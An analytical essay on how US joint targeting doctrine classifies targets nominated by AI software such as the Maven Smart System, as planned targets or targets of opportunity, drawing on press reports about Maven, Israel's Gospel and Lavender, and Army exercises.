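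The software also combines the detection with other reports, which is called data fusion. US Central Command, which runs operations in the Middle East, fed Maven data from 179 sources in 2024, according to reporting by the journalist Katrina Manson that CSIS cites. In the example above, suppose that a radio sensor picks up a launcher's signals near 80 percent of the flagged launchers and 4 percent of the other flagged vehicles. Keeping only the vehicles with both reports leaves 72 launchers and about 20 others, which raises the share of real launchers from 15 percent to 78 percent. This gain depends on the second report being independent of the first. An analyst's note about the same satellite image adds little, but software that treats it as separate evidence will still raise the score.

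False reports can also enter at this stage. *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* (Lillis and Cohen, 2026) describes a report that circulated across the US military during the war with Iran. It said a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying components of a nuclear weapons program, and the military began planning a response. The case closely resembles the 2018 edition's example of a time-sensitive target, a vessel carrying weapons of mass destruction toward the force.

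The software can then rank the object against others, for example by the threat it poses, the commander's priorities and how soon a weapon could reach it. An object's rank may change even if nothing about the object does. The battery in the orchard moves up three places if aircraft destroy the three batteries ranked above it.

Finally, the system shows the result to an operator, who accepts, corrects or rejects the label. CSIS calls this human validation, but the term is narrower here than in the joint publication. An operator who agrees that the yellow box contains a rocket launcher has confirmed what the object is, but not that it meets the legal and command requirements for a target.

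The sequence repeats as new data come in. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, said in September that commanders now get new satellite images in minutes instead of hours, with target detections already marked (Defense One, *Maven is becoming the Pentagon's everything app*, 2026).

### Four outputs that people run together

"AI-generated target" can refer to at least four outputs. The software may find a new object, locate a known one again, re-rank a list, or pair a target with a weapon. The table applies the 2018 edition's classes to each.

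| Output | Example | Can it produce an unanticipated target? | Can it affect whether a target is planned? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding a new object | A satellite image shows a rocket battery that is on no list | Yes, if the strike cannot wait | Only after staff validate and list the object and arrange an action |
| Relocating a known object | A drone finds the missile launcher that planners expected in the valley | No, if the match is correct | Yes, if the prepared action will not work at the new location |
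| Re-ranking a list | The fuel depot moves from 80th to 12th on a draft list | No | Only if the commander approves the depot for the period and forces receive the task |
| Pairing a target with a weapon | The software recommends a particular aircraft for the radar station | No | Only if someone with authority turns the recommendation into an arranged action |

Only the first output bears directly on whether a target is unanticipated, because the other three start with an object the system already has on record. Those three can still affect whether a listed target is planned or unscheduled. If the launcher leaves the valley and no prepared action can reach it, it may become unscheduled, but it does not become unanticipated, because it is still on the joint or restricted target list.

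A record in the software does not put a target on a target list. If the system found the battery on Monday and updates its position on Tuesday, Tuesday's output is a relocation in the software, but under doctrine the battery is still on no target list unless someone validated it in between. Likewise, if the software ranks 500 unvalidated detections, a battery ranked first has no more doctrinal standing than one ranked last.

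### The Maven Smart System in late 2026

Maven grew out of Project Maven, which the Pentagon launched in 2017 to detect and track objects in surveillance footage. It now covers all four outputs. DefenseScoop's *DOD components face 'aggressive' timeline for Maven Smart System transition* (2026) describes a public demonstration Stanley gave in March. A user clicks on an object to make it a detection and moves it into a workflow. The system then proposes courses of action, and the user chooses one, along with an aircraft or other asset to carry it out. CSIS reports that users can compare assets by distance, fuel and time to strike, then order the strike and watch its effects through the same interface. Stanley said this work had previously taken eight or nine systems.

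Every US combatant command uses Maven. A senior Pentagon official quoted in *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* (Harper, 2026) said the number of users rose from about 50,000 in January 2026 to more than 100,000 in September. Many of these users probably never handle a target, since Defense One reports that the Pentagon also uses the system for logistics, force readiness and budget data.

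On March 9, Deputy Defense Secretary Steve Feinberg ordered officials to make Maven a program of record, a formal acquisition program with steadier funding, by the end of September. His memo also moved oversight from the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which had produced the computer-vision models, to Stanley's office. Harper, writing eight days before the deadline, did not report whether the offices had finished the transition.

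Officials say that Maven speeds up decisions without making them. *Beyond Targeting* (Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco, 2026) quotes Admiral Brad Cooper, who leads Central Command, as writing in March that "humans will always make final decisions on what to shoot". A former senior defense official told DefenseScoop that AI was not running the war in the Middle East, although the demonstration made it easy to think it was, and that the demonstration had not shown everything Maven does. Both statements are about who decides on a strike, and both could be true whether software proposed most of the targets or very few.

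### How fast the system works

The most widely repeated figure is about staff size. According to Probasco, roughly 20 people using Maven in the 18th Airborne Corps matched the performance of an Operation Iraqi Freedom targeting cell that had more than 2,000. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco date the corps's result to 2022 and the Iraq operation to 2003.

The corps achieved this in an exercise series called Scarlet Dragon, which begins with simulations and ends with live fire at practice targets. The older cell worked in a war against an enemy that was trying to hide. Probasco also deliberately left out operational details, so the comparison is good evidence that the corps needed fewer staff but weak evidence about how accurate the nominations were.

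In one exercise, algorithms detected mock enemy equipment in North Carolina and Nevada. The corps passed targets to an artillery brigade in Nevada, which fired live rounds, and a B-52 dropped live bombs in North Carolina, according to the Field Artillery Association's *XVIII Airborne Corps BAS-T Employment*. The corps also showed it could complete the sensitive-target approval process within two hours. Two hours might be fast enough for a known missile site, but the rocket battery could have moved by then.

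Probasco describes 1,000 decisions an hour as a goal of Army leaders, and the decisions include dismissing targets as well as choosing them. The corps ran an exercise under that name in June 2023 to check that its data were ready. Tom's Hardware, relaying a report by The Register, attributes to Vice Admiral Frank Whitworth of the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency the stronger claim that Maven can generate 1,000 targeting recommendations an hour. A recommendation could be a new object or a weapon for a target that has been on a list for years.

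The wartime figures are for strikes. The United States hit more than 1,000 targets with Maven's help in the first 24 hours of the Iran war. CSIS describes this as ten times what was possible before the system existed. Stanley stated in a sworn declaration that the military used AI to deploy over 2,000 munitions against 2,000 distinct targets within 96 hours, according to Task & Purpose's *AI is meant to speed up ‘kill chain,’ not control it*. Harper reports that he later gave a total of 13,000 targets in 38 days, which is about 340 a day.

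At 1,000 recommendations an hour, Maven would produce 24,000 in a day, nearly twice the number of targets struck in those 38 days. If most of the recommendations were new objects, staff would have to reject or postpone the great majority.

None of these officials separated planned targets from targets of opportunity, or targets that software found from those that analysts already knew about. The first day's total may well include many targets that staff had prepared before the war, so a high strike rate is poor evidence that the targets were unanticipated.

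### Language models and ranked lists

Computer-vision models work on images, while large language models work mainly on text. In Maven, language models let users query the data in ordinary English and ask for possible courses of action. Sean Batir, a former chief technology officer for Maven at the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, told Manson that language models can find patterns over time in thousands of computer-vision detections. An unnamed official at the agency told her that language models make targeting five times faster, on top of a tenfold gain from computer vision.

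Staff can also use a language model to rank a list they give it. One Maven tool lets users analyze documents they upload, which could include a draft target list. CSIS does not describe a confirmed case of ranking, but the tool seems to allow it. An officer could upload 60 nominations and the commander's priorities, then ask which 20 to consider first.

The model's answer would not change any target's class. If all 60 are on the joint target list, they remain known, validated targets regardless of how the model orders them. But language models sometimes omit items or make them up, so staff would need to check that the answer contains the same 60 entries. An extra entry would need the same scrutiny as any new detection. The officer could also ask the model to search intelligence reports for targets missing from the list, in which case the model would be finding objects rather than ranking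 them.

The order might also change if the Pentagon switched models. Maven has relied on Claude, from the AI company Anthropic. The Pentagon labeled Anthropic a supply-chain risk in 2026, after the company refused contract terms that would have allowed any lawful use of Claude. In August, a federal judge permanently blocked that designation, according to *Federal Court Strikes Down Pentagon AI Ban* (Prior, 2026). Pentagon officials have said they will not depend on a single supplier again.

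Newer tools make the four outputs harder to tell apart. Tucker (2026), in *Agentic-AI tool aims to give US commanders new target options 'within seconds'*, reports on software agents, which can carry out a series of steps without a separate instruction for each. A new "target option" might be a previously unseen object or another way to strike a known one, and only a previously unseen object could be unanticipated.

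### Target banks built before a conflict

Software can also keep a bank of possible targets up to date before fighting starts, as Israel has reportedly done. This use comes closest to deliberate targeting, because analysts may have weeks or months to study each entry.

Israel's Gospel and Lavender systems propose different kinds of targets. *Stop Saying "AI"* (Wood, Robbins and colleagues, 2026) describes Gospel as a system that locates and evaluates buildings, bridges, tunnels and other infrastructure, using drone footage, intercepted communications and surveillance data. Israel says that a human must always approve any lethal or destructive action, and has defended its use of Gospel by likening the system to a glorified Excel sheet. Lavender is essentially a database of people. It gives each person a risk score based on factors such as phone patterns, social media connections and frequent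 changes of address, and flags those with the highest scores for possible lethal action.

Most public information about Lavender comes from journalists' interviews with Israeli intelligence analysts. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) says early reports that operators had only seconds to decide were probably wrong, and attributes the way Israel used Lavender to the confidence levels that human commanders accepted.

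US doctrine does not govern Israeli operations, but its classes can be applied to a target bank. Suppose that software finds an ammunition store a year before a war, a board validates it, and the commander approves a strike for the first night. The store is a scheduled target, even though software proposed it. A person whose score rises overnight may have been in the database for years, but an entry that no board has validated does not meet the 2018 edition's requirements for a planned target.

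US commands have a similar starting point. The Joint Chiefs of Staff write that regional combatant commands keep databases of targets for their campaign and contingency plans, and can normally give a new joint force a target list from those databases. Palantir's documentation for Maven lists AI-enabled deliberate planning among the system's basic capabilities, so a Maven nomination need not come from dynamic targeting.

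### The 2018 appendix on automation

The 2018 edition includes an appendix on targeting automation, which the Joint Chiefs of Staff define as using computers and databases to develop, record and share targeting information faster. They call it "decision support technology" and warn staff not to rely on it for expertise. They also say commanders should automate steps where possible in both deliberate and dynamic targeting, so under the appendix, the use of software does not determine which process a target belongs to.

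The appendix mostly describes people using software to search for and record targets. Staff look through databases, model how an enemy's power or fuel network fits together, and open electronic target folders, which the system compiles from several databases on request. A national intelligence database holds all target lists and the no-strike list, and it copies its contents across networks. The Joint Chiefs of Staff tell staff not to depend on local databases. If software compared a detection with an outdated local copy, a target already on a list could look new.

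In 2018, no single tool automated the whole process. Stanley now describes Maven as one system that goes from identifying a target to acting on it, so the appendix looks out of date on this point.

The Joint Chiefs of Staff also write that processes involving "rapidly changing or perishable data" are poorly suited to automation. Their example is a system that pulls in weather data automatically. A user might not understand the data's weaknesses or know whether a weather specialist had reviewed it, and might then base a risky targeting decision on expired information.

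This warning seems to conflict with an earlier passage, in which the Joint Chiefs of Staff call automating the flow of information "even more critical" for dynamic targeting, where data expire fastest. Both passages can hold if software moves the information quickly and a specialist judges whether it is still good enough to use. The missile launcher's position is perishable, like a weather report, because the crew may drive away minutes after a satellite passes. For such data, the Joint Chiefs of Staff advise consulting experts on whether automated information is suitable, but they set no maximum age for it and do not require a new check each time software updates a record.

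## The case that a validated machine nomination is a planned target

On one reading of the 2018 edition, a machine nomination is a lead, much like a tip from an informant, and is itself neither planned nor unanticipated. If people validate the object, put it on a target list and arrange action against it, it becomes a planned target, just as it would if an analyst had noticed it first. The Joint Chiefs of Staff do not state this reading in that edition.

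### The argument from the text

The argument has five premises:

1. A planned target is one that staff know to exist and against which someone has arranged action. The definition does not cover who or what first noticed it.
2. An unanticipated target is on neither the joint nor the restricted target list, so an object on either list cannot be unanticipated.
3. All targets except unanticipated ones should flow from deliberate targeting. A listed object therefore belongs to the group that deliberate targeting is supposed to produce.
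4. Deliberate targeting leads to targets being "properly vetted and validated" and placed on the right list. People do this work, wherever the lead came from.
5. A listed target with action arranged for the current cycle is planned, and one without it is unscheduled.

It follows that a machine nomination becomes a planned target once people have validated it, listed it and arranged action against it.

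The third premise rules out a separate stream for machine nominations. If a listed object is not unanticipated, it should have gone through the same process as every other listed object. But the premise cannot show that a target is planned, because "should" sets a standard rather than a definition, and unscheduled targets are also supposed to come from deliberate targeting. The first and fifth premises settle whether the object is planned.

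The strongest support is the definition of unanticipated targets, which allows staff to validate and list such a target if the strike can wait. A target that was unanticipated when it was found can therefore become a planned target later. If that is true of a rocket battery that a drone crew found by chance, it is hard to see why it would not be true of one that software detected.

The drafters also knew that software could help propose targets. In the 2018 appendix on automation, the Joint Chiefs of Staff describe the Joint Targeting Toolbox, a software package whose functions include nominating targets for attack. They did not create a separate class for targets nominated this way. This is modest evidence of how the drafters would have viewed a computer-vision model that flags vehicles on its own, because the toolbox was a much simpler aid.

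The 2018 edition does not name software among the usual proposers, but that passage concerns nominations for a particular period, which come after validation. The Joint Chiefs of Staff do not specify who must identify the object earlier, when staff first open a folder on it. A planned target that began as a machine nomination has been through both stages, and people made the later nomination.

A software record doesn't mean that anyone on the staff knows the object is there, so under this reading a target is "known to exist" only once a person has confirmed it. The argument would therefore fail for an entry that software had placed on the joint target list by itself.

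That condition may matter more under the April 2026 revision, which reportedly lets AI systems start some steps under human supervision. The argument is unaffected if software opens a folder or submits a development nomination, because both steps come before validation. If software could also validate targets, the fourth premise would no longer hold. Amoussou reports that military officials still decide on the use of force, but validation comes earlier, and he does not say who performs it under the new text.

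### Why listing alone is not enough

The table follows the rocket battery in the orchard through one week, on the assumption that software flagged it in a satellite image.

| Time | What people have done | Class if the strike came with no further planning |
|---|---|---|
| Monday morning | Nothing yet | Unanticipated |
| Monday evening | Analysts have built a folder and put the battery on the candidate target list | Unanticipated, by elimination |
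| Tuesday | A board has validated the battery and put it on the joint target list | Unscheduled |
| Wednesday | The commander has approved the battery for the next period, and a crew has orders to strike at 2 a.m. | Scheduled |
| Wednesday, if the battery keeps moving | The commander has approved it, and planners have prepared a strike without setting a time | On-call |

On Tuesday the battery has passed every check needed for listing, but it is still a target of opportunity because no action has been arranged against it. A headquarters that counted all its validated machine nominations as planned would misclassify every target in this position.

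The on-call class depends on the commander expecting to find the target in time, so it suits mobile objects that software repeatedly finds. If a battery moves every few hours, that expectation may be unreasonable when the staff get one satellite image a day, but reasonable when software marks the battery in new images every few minutes. Such frequent updates could therefore let planners treat more mobile objects as planned targets.

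The definitions are less clear about a target that makes the prioritized list but is assigned no aircraft. This can happen if the commander approves a list that includes targets below the cut line. Such targets are not planned, because nobody has arranged action against them. They do not quite fit the definition of unscheduled targets either, because they were nominated and made the list. "Unscheduled" is still the better label, because the broader category of targets of opportunity covers anything not selected for action in the current cycle. The problem would come up more often if software helped staff validate many more targets than the force could strike.

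### The practical case for finishing files earlier

A practical argument also supports this view. Planned targets generally get fuller checks than targets that staff handle in a hurry. If software helps staff finish files sooner, more targets should get those fuller checks.

Suppose components must submit their nominations for the next period by noon, and software flags the battery at 6 a.m. If the file takes eight hours to prepare, the staff finish at 2 p.m. and miss the deadline. If software cuts the work to three hours, they finish at 9 a.m., leaving three hours for the board to validate the battery and a component to nominate it. The battery can then be a planned target in the next period.

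Retired General Joseph Votel, who led US Central Command from 2016 to 2019, favors using AI in target selection for much this reason. He told Task & Purpose that his command often left much of its information unused because it had too few analysts. Thunderforge, a Pentagon project launched in March 2025, is also meant to help with planning. Amoussou describes it as combining intelligence with battlefield sensor data to give commanders analysis faster.

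Software can also add checks to a file. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Can AI Help Targeteers Curb Civilian Casualties?* describes a Palantir tool that searches within a chosen distance of a proposed target for schools, hospitals, housing and other civilian sites. It always searches the no-strike list, which can be out of date, and users can add other sources. Palantir sees potential in phone location data, recent photographs and reports from aid workers, which staff would struggle to review by hand at the speed of the targeting cycle. But the user chooses the distance, the added sources and the number of checks, so the search could be thorough or very thin.

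Analysis accounts for only part of the time it takes to approve a target. Retired Lieutenant General David Deptula told the magazine that in 2015, during operations against the Islamic State in Syria, planners said approval could take more than 45 days. He blamed policy, which barred commanders from attacking some targets unless they were completely certain there would be no collateral damage. Better software might provide some of that certainty, but it could not remove the requirement.

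Staff may not use the time saved to build fuller files, either. In June 2025, an Air Force squadron in Nevada tested an AI tool that gives dynamic targeting teams recommendations in real time, Air & Space Forces Magazine reports. A tool like that speeds up dynamic targeting, but the targets still go through that hurried process. Staff could also use the time to propose more targets. A Washington Post investigation, cited by Lauren Spink of the nonprofit Center for Civilians in Conflict, found that the Israeli military used AI tools in its war in Gaza to generate targets and keep up the pace of strikes after it had exhausted a list compiled over years.

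Deptula expects a war with China to involve thousands or even tens of thousands of targets a day. At that volume, a staff without software could prepare full files for only a small fraction of them. But he does not expect to use the civilian-harm tools against an invasion force or a deeply buried command center, where he sees little risk to civilians. An unnamed Pentagon official was more worried, and told the magazine that relying on speed puts civilians at much higher risk. Software would therefore allow a headquarters to put more targets through the fuller process, but whether that happens depends on how commanders use the time.

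### Who takes a similar position

US officials regularly say that people make the decisions. In March, Admiral Brad Cooper said that humans will always decide what to shoot and when to shoot, according to DefenseScoop. He added that AI tools can do in seconds work that used to take hours and sometimes days. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told the Senate Armed Services Committee that "AI is not making lethal decisions", according to a CNN story carried by the television station KTVZ.

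These statements are compatible with the argument but give it little direct support. Cooper and Hegseth were talking about the decision to strike, which a person also makes for unanticipated targets. Showing that a target was planned would require evidence that people had also made the earlier decisions to validate it, list it and arrange action against it.

Global Security Review's *Why the "First AI War" is Still a Human Struggle* (2026) comes closer. In it, Matthew Fecteau, an Army lieutenant colonel writing in a personal capacity, describes analysts verifying the intelligence, legal teams reviewing it and commanders making the final decision. He also cites the Army's targeting manual, under which commanders remain the final approval authority. He says machines may help with detection, which is roughly the role of a lead, but he does not discuss target classes.

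People also continue to check a target after it has been listed. The U.S. Air Force instruction *Support to Unit Level Targeting* (June 2026) requires analysts in flying units to evaluate the target files they receive from higher headquarters. They check the location data and the weapon calculations for their own aircraft. If they adjust the weapon solution, they must submit the change to the engagement authority for validation before the mission. These duties apply whether a person or a program first proposed the target.

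The clearest description of a machine nomination as a lead comes from a legal account of Israeli practice. Under that account, the Israel Defense Forces use AI systems only to gather intelligence, early in the targeting process. People then corroborate the intelligence, and legal advisers check the facts and whether an attack would be lawful. A commander is expected to start from the sensor data, image timestamps and intercepted communications behind a proposal, and then apply professional judgment. The account is a reply to critics who argue that software proposes targets too quickly for people to take the precautions that the law of war requires.

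This account would need changes to apply to the United States, because it concerns the lawfulness of attacks under Israeli procedures and US doctrine has its own target classes. American software also does more than supply leads. RUSI's *Modern Targeting in European Militaries* (2026), from a London defense think tank, describes the US as using Maven to host, manage and "even automate" its targeting workflows. If the same system finds the battery, helps to fill in its folder and recommends an aircraft, an American version of the argument has to rely on people having made the necessary decision at each stage, because the software's role does not end early.

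None of these officials or writers claims that a validated machine nomination is a planned target under the joint publication. They support the premise that people make the important decisions, and the classification follows only from combining that premise with the 2018 definitions.

### When listing takes minutes

The main objection is that list status may no longer show much about how carefully people examined a target. Listing a target used to take time because analysts had to research it, write up the file and bring it to a board. If software does most of this work, calling a target "planned" may mean little more than that it has been entered in a database.

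For example, software could flag the battery at 10:00 and have a draft folder ready at 10:05. An officer with delegated authority validates the target at 10:08. A component nominates it, another delegate adds it to the prioritized list at 10:15, and a crew receives orders to strike at 10:45. Judged only by the steps completed, the battery is a scheduled target. But people may have spent less time on it than a careful operations team would spend on an unanticipated target.

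No public evidence shows a US headquarters completing the whole sequence this quickly, but each step is plausible. Tucker reports on an agentic tool meant to give commanders new target options within seconds, and on continuing concerns about how to govern such agents. Fecteau writes that fewer people can now do in minutes what once took a large staff weeks. He worries that they will increasingly confirm a model's reasoning when they should challenge it.

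Others doubt that human approval is enough at this speed. Oliverio's *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (2026) reports that witnesses told Congress in September that human approval may not ensure control over AI-enabled decisions. *Testing the Limits* (2026), on the international law blog Opinio Juris, adds that these systems turn context-dependent assessments into numerical thresholds and predictions, which can steer commanders toward the machine's choice. If that is right, even a validator with plenty of time could consider too little.

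The 2018 edition sets no minimum time for developing or validating a target, so any rule that planned targets need a week of study, or even a day, would have to come from another source. The Joint Chiefs of Staff accept that a crisis may force analysts to shorten their study of how an enemy system fits together, as long as they still gather enough intelligence to meet the operational and legal requirements.

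The reply has some merit apart from its wording. Time is a poor measure of scrutiny, since a file may sit in a queue for most of a 45-day approval. Two analysts who spend 20 minutes comparing fresh images of the orchard may learn more than a board did from an old file. If software fetches the images and fills in the forms, the analysts can spend more of those 20 minutes assessing the target.

But the reply shows only that fast listing is allowed, and leaves open how much work a validation must involve. The premise about deliberate targeting refers to targets that staff have "properly" vetted and validated, but the Joint Chiefs of Staff do not define "properly". They write that procedures for adding targets to a list must be "responsive and verifiable". Responsiveness favors speed, while verifiability seems to require a way to check later how a target got onto the list, though a timestamp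 and the approving officer's name might be enough.

The number of targets makes this harder. A validation board that meets for two hours can give each of 20 candidates six minutes, but each of 240 candidates only 30 seconds, even if every file is complete. Software can shorten the preparation far more easily than it can shorten the time a board needs to understand a file. The Pentagon's 2016 instruction on target development, quoted by Aftergood, warns that in extreme cases a failure of "due diligence" can have negative strategic repercussions. A board could meet every formal requirement for listing a target and still fail to exercise due diligence.

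The view can therefore take a literal or a stricter form. In the literal form, the battery is a planned target as soon as the required entries and orders exist, however quickly people made them. This form is easy to apply and fits the definitions, but calling a target planned then gives little assurance about how well people scrutinized it. In the stricter form, listing counts only if people properly validated the target, so an officer could not tell from the list alone whether the battery was planned and would have to find out who validated it and what they examined.

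## The case that a machine nomination during execution is a target of opportunity

Another reading of the 2018 edition classifies targets by when they are nominated. Under this reading, any target nominated after the staff have chosen the targets for the current cycle is a target of opportunity, however good its file is. It is unscheduled if it is already on the joint or restricted target list, and unanticipated if it is on neither.

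### The argument from timing

The Joint Chiefs of Staff call timing "the primary factor" in whether deliberate or dynamic targeting applies. Their glossary defines a target of opportunity as one "identified too late, or not selected for action in time" for deliberate targeting. A nomination during execution meets one of these two conditions. If software flags a rocket battery this morning, the staff have identified it too late for today's plan. The staff may also have known about a radar station for weeks but not selected it in time, because software moved it to the top of the ranking only this afternoon.

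Neither half mentions the quality of the file. According to the older edition of the U.S. Air Force's targeting publication, detailed planning for an air tasking order generally begins 72 hours before the order takes effect, and a headquarters usually has five orders at different stages. Once the headquarters publishes an order, its staff make changes through dynamic targeting. Software might finish a perfect file on the battery within five minutes and still be too late for today's order, though in time for Thursday's.

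This reading conflicts with the previous one when staff list a target very quickly, for example if they list the battery and order a strike within 45 minutes of detecting it. The battery is a scheduled target if judged by the steps completed, but a target of opportunity if judged by timing, because the new entry changed a plan already under way. The older U.S. Air Force edition supports the argument from timing, since it applies the term dynamic targeting to everything outside the day's preplanned targets. The 2018 joint edition has no exact cutoff, but the argument from timing is more convincing here because otherwise a headquarters could turn any target of opportunity into a planned one by adding it to the list just before the strike.

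The history of the labels also supports this case. When the Joint Chiefs of Staff dropped the name "immediate" targeting, which refers to time, they tied its replacement to targets of opportunity.

The argument does not cover on-call targets, which the staff selected in time even if their position is new, or newly found targets that can wait for deliberate targeting.

### What "expected to be present" could mean

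Planned targets differ from targets of opportunity in timing, while unscheduled targets differ from unanticipated ones in what the staff knew and expected. In the main text of their 2018 doctrine, the Joint Chiefs of Staff describe unanticipated targets as unknown or "not expected to be present" in the operational environment, but they use "not expected to exist" in the glossary.

The difference matters for a launcher that analysts know about but believe to be in another country. If it turns up near the front, it is unanticipated under the main text's definition, because analysts did not expect it to be there, but not under the glossary's, because they knew it existed. If the launcher is on the joint target list, it is unscheduled under both definitions.

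The harder case is a model that predicts, from roads, terrain and past movements, that launchers will appear in a certain forest tomorrow. Suppose the enemy has 40 identical launchers that move independently, and each has a 3 percent chance of being there. The chance that at least one will be in the forest is 1 − 0.97⁴⁰, or about 70 percent. The staff would be right to expect a launcher but would have no reason to expect any particular one.

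Whether planners "expected" the target therefore depends on whether the word refers to a type of object, a type in a given place, or an individual object. To compare the three, suppose planners acted on the prediction by adding "a launcher in the forest" to the joint target list, described only by type and area, and preparing a strike without setting a time. The next day, software detects a launcher that nobody has seen before.

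| What the staff must have expected | Class if the launcher is in the forest | Class if it is 40 kilometers away, beyond the prepared strike |
|---|---|---|
| The type | On-call | Unscheduled |
| The type in that place | On-call | Unanticipated |
| That individual launcher | Unanticipated | Unanticipated |

If expecting the type is enough, the list entry covers every launcher of that model, including one that appears where no prepared strike can reach it. Very little would then be unanticipated in a war against a well-studied army, because analysts would already know most of its equipment. If the staff must have expected the individual launcher, far more targets would be unanticipated, including one that arrives while the crew is waiting for it over the forest.

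If planners had listed and prepared nothing, all three answers would give the same class. The launcher could not be unscheduled, because it would be on no list, or on-call, because no one would have arranged a strike. By elimination, it would be unanticipated, even if the model had predicted its arrival to the minute, because a prediction affects the class only when people act on it.

The text offers some support for each answer. Target lists record entities, which suggests particular objects, although an entry for a whole missile battalion might cover all its launchers. But a detection in the find step can follow the path for planned targets if it meets requirements that staff set during deliberate targeting, and a launcher could meet them without anyone recognizing the individual vehicle.

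The older U.S. Air Force edition is evidence against classifying a target as anticipated only because its type was expected. It tells commanders to anticipate what a sensor may find and not to ask for unfocused detection. If anticipating the type of result were enough, every target found by a properly directed sensor would count as anticipated. The same edition also lists predicting where targets will probably emerge as a preparation for dynamic targeting, so staff can predict a location and still treat what they find there as a target of opportunity.

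The most workable test for on-call targets is whether the target matches a type and place that planners wrote down beforehand. If the enemy replaced a launcher in a valley with an identical one overnight, the crew could not tell the difference, and the prepared strike would work just as well. The test leaves borderline cases, such as a launcher parked two kilometers outside the forest that planners specified. It also assumes that the April 2026 revision has kept the definitions.

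### What Army divisions do in exercises

Retired Brigadier General Mark Odom, in *Deliberate versus Dynamic Targeting*, raises the same borderline cases for the Army. He asks whether a target still counts as deliberate if a sensor must search more than a kilometer or two from the planned location or staff must rearrange the airspace before the strike. He also asks how to classify a target that a unit selected for action but that an unassigned sensor found and an unassigned weapon struck.

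Odom commanded the 75th Ranger Regiment and is now a senior mentor in the Army's Mission Command Training Program. He reports that in multiple Warfighter exercises, which train headquarters staffs, divisions uniformly dropped their deliberate plans on the day of execution and found and struck targets dynamically. He does not say how many exercises or strikes this covers. The divisions also did not track battle damage separately for deliberate and dynamic targeting, so we cannot tell from their records which worked better.

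The search areas suggest that the deliberate plans were weak from the start. Odom argues that a deliberate plan needs search areas of at most one or two square kilometers, so that a sensor can find a specific target with little redirection. In the exercises, the areas covered tens of square kilometers and did not change during the 96-hour targeting cycle.

Odom writes that some commanders see the deliberate targeting process as unachievable and inflexible. Technology has also made deliberate targeting less necessary. A division that relied on ground radars and scouts had to predict where the enemy would be, but one with satellite access can switch its attention between areas hundreds of kilometers apart almost at once. Odom expects AI-enabled collection to make dynamic targeting "exponentially easier" and to remove its geographic limits.

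He also writes that the multi-service manual on dynamic targeting does not make clear whether an "unanticipated" target is one missing from the high-payoff target list or one on the list but in an unanticipated location. A high-payoff target is one whose loss would contribute significantly to the friendly plan's success. The current version of the manual, ALSSA's *Multi-Service Tactics, Techniques, and Procedures for Dynamic Targeting* (2022), has restricted distribution, so outsiders cannot readily check the wording.

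The 2018 joint edition partly answers Odom's question because it refers to the joint and restricted target lists, not the high-payoff list. A launcher model might be at the top of a division's high-payoff list while a particular launcher is on neither joint list. If that launcher appears without warning, it is unanticipated. Odom quotes the joint publications on air operations and fire support but not the one on targeting, and his complaint that joint doctrine draws no clear distinction is somewhat too strong. The complaint is fair, though, when planners have listed a launcher by type and area and it appears in the next valley, because neither the joint nor the Army texts he discusses settle that case.

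Odom's account is good evidence that staffs treat most of what they find during execution as targets to strike through dynamic targeting. It does not show that all those targets were targets of opportunity, since units normally strike on-call targets through the same process. Odom also does not recommend giving up deliberate targeting. He describes divisions as stuck in a "targeting halfway house", where they often lack the skill to carry out their deliberate plans and have not organized themselves to run a dynamic process.

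### Speed and its costs

The operational case for accepting the label is that mobile targets can move before the next order. Chance Smith's *The Continued Evolution of Air Force Targeting* reviews six air campaigns since 1995. In the 1999 Kosovo campaign, NATO had no dynamic targeting team, which slowed its efforts to find and destroy dispersed Serbian forces. In Iraq in 2003, a dynamic targeting cell of 25 people developed more than 3,000 targets in three weeks and assigned over 2,000 of them for attack, or nearly 100 a day.

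If an officer treats the rocket battery as a target of opportunity, a similar cell can start work on it at once, under authority the commander has already delegated. Jesse Crifasi, a retired Army targeting officer, writes in an article for the Modern War Institute at West Point that time is the most compelling measure of how well AI performs in targeting. He also wants doctrine to specify the points at which a human must intervene. That would matter most in a fast process, where staff under pressure might otherwise skip them.

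Odom adds that dynamic targeting is more accurate, because the unit aims at the enemy's actual location rather than a predicted one. But he reports that the coordination needed to redirect sensors and weapons often takes so long that the target information goes stale. If the battery stays in the orchard for 30 minutes and clearing the airspace takes 40, classifying the target correctly will not help the unit strike it in time.

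Haste also leaves staff less time to build the file and choose a weapon. The older U.S. Air Force edition warns that staff may give less thought to fuze settings and the direction of attack, and may divert aircraft with less suitable munitions. This raises the risk of failure, collateral damage and harm to friendly troops. The aircrew may also fly without the jamming and attacks on air defenses that would support a planned mission. Software can recommend a weapon within seconds, but only from those the available aircraft already carry.

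Odom notes that dynamic targeting pushes units toward standard munition loads, which are adequate for many targets but ideal for few. Dynamic targeting also tends to exclude nonlethal methods because they generally take too long to arrange.

Smith writes that the shorter timelines contributed to higher-than-expected civilian casualties early in the war in Afghanistan in 2001. This evidence comes from only one campaign, fought before the Air Force had built up its corps of trained analysts, and he does not estimate how many of the deaths were due to haste.

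Staff capacity is another limit. According to Odom, most divisions can assemble only one round-the-clock team of analysts for dynamic targeting without reinforcement, and should consider how to create two, three or four. If a team needs 20 minutes to confirm and locate each target, it can process 72 a day. If software raises detections from 100 to 1,000, the team will still process 72 unless the software also shortens the 20 minutes. The same analysts are also supposed to answer the commander's other questions about the enemy, and each hour they spend on new detections leaves less time for those questions.

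### Does the exception absorb the rule?

Critics of the timing argument can object that continuous nomination would reverse the rule that targets should normally come from deliberate targeting. If software proposes targets every few minutes, most proposals will arrive after the staff have chosen the day's targets. Nearly every target would then be a target of opportunity, so the label would do little to distinguish one target from another.

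The reversal came before the current software. Smith reports that dynamic targeting accounted for 85 percent of strikes in the campaign against the Islamic State from 2014 to 2018, and that most strikes in Iraq in 2003 were also against dynamic targets. Some of these may have been on-call targets under the joint definitions, but the figures still suggest that the rule has long described what commanders want more than what happens in a war. Prepared lists also run out, as in Libya in 2011, where the coalition had struck its initial strategic targets within a few days.

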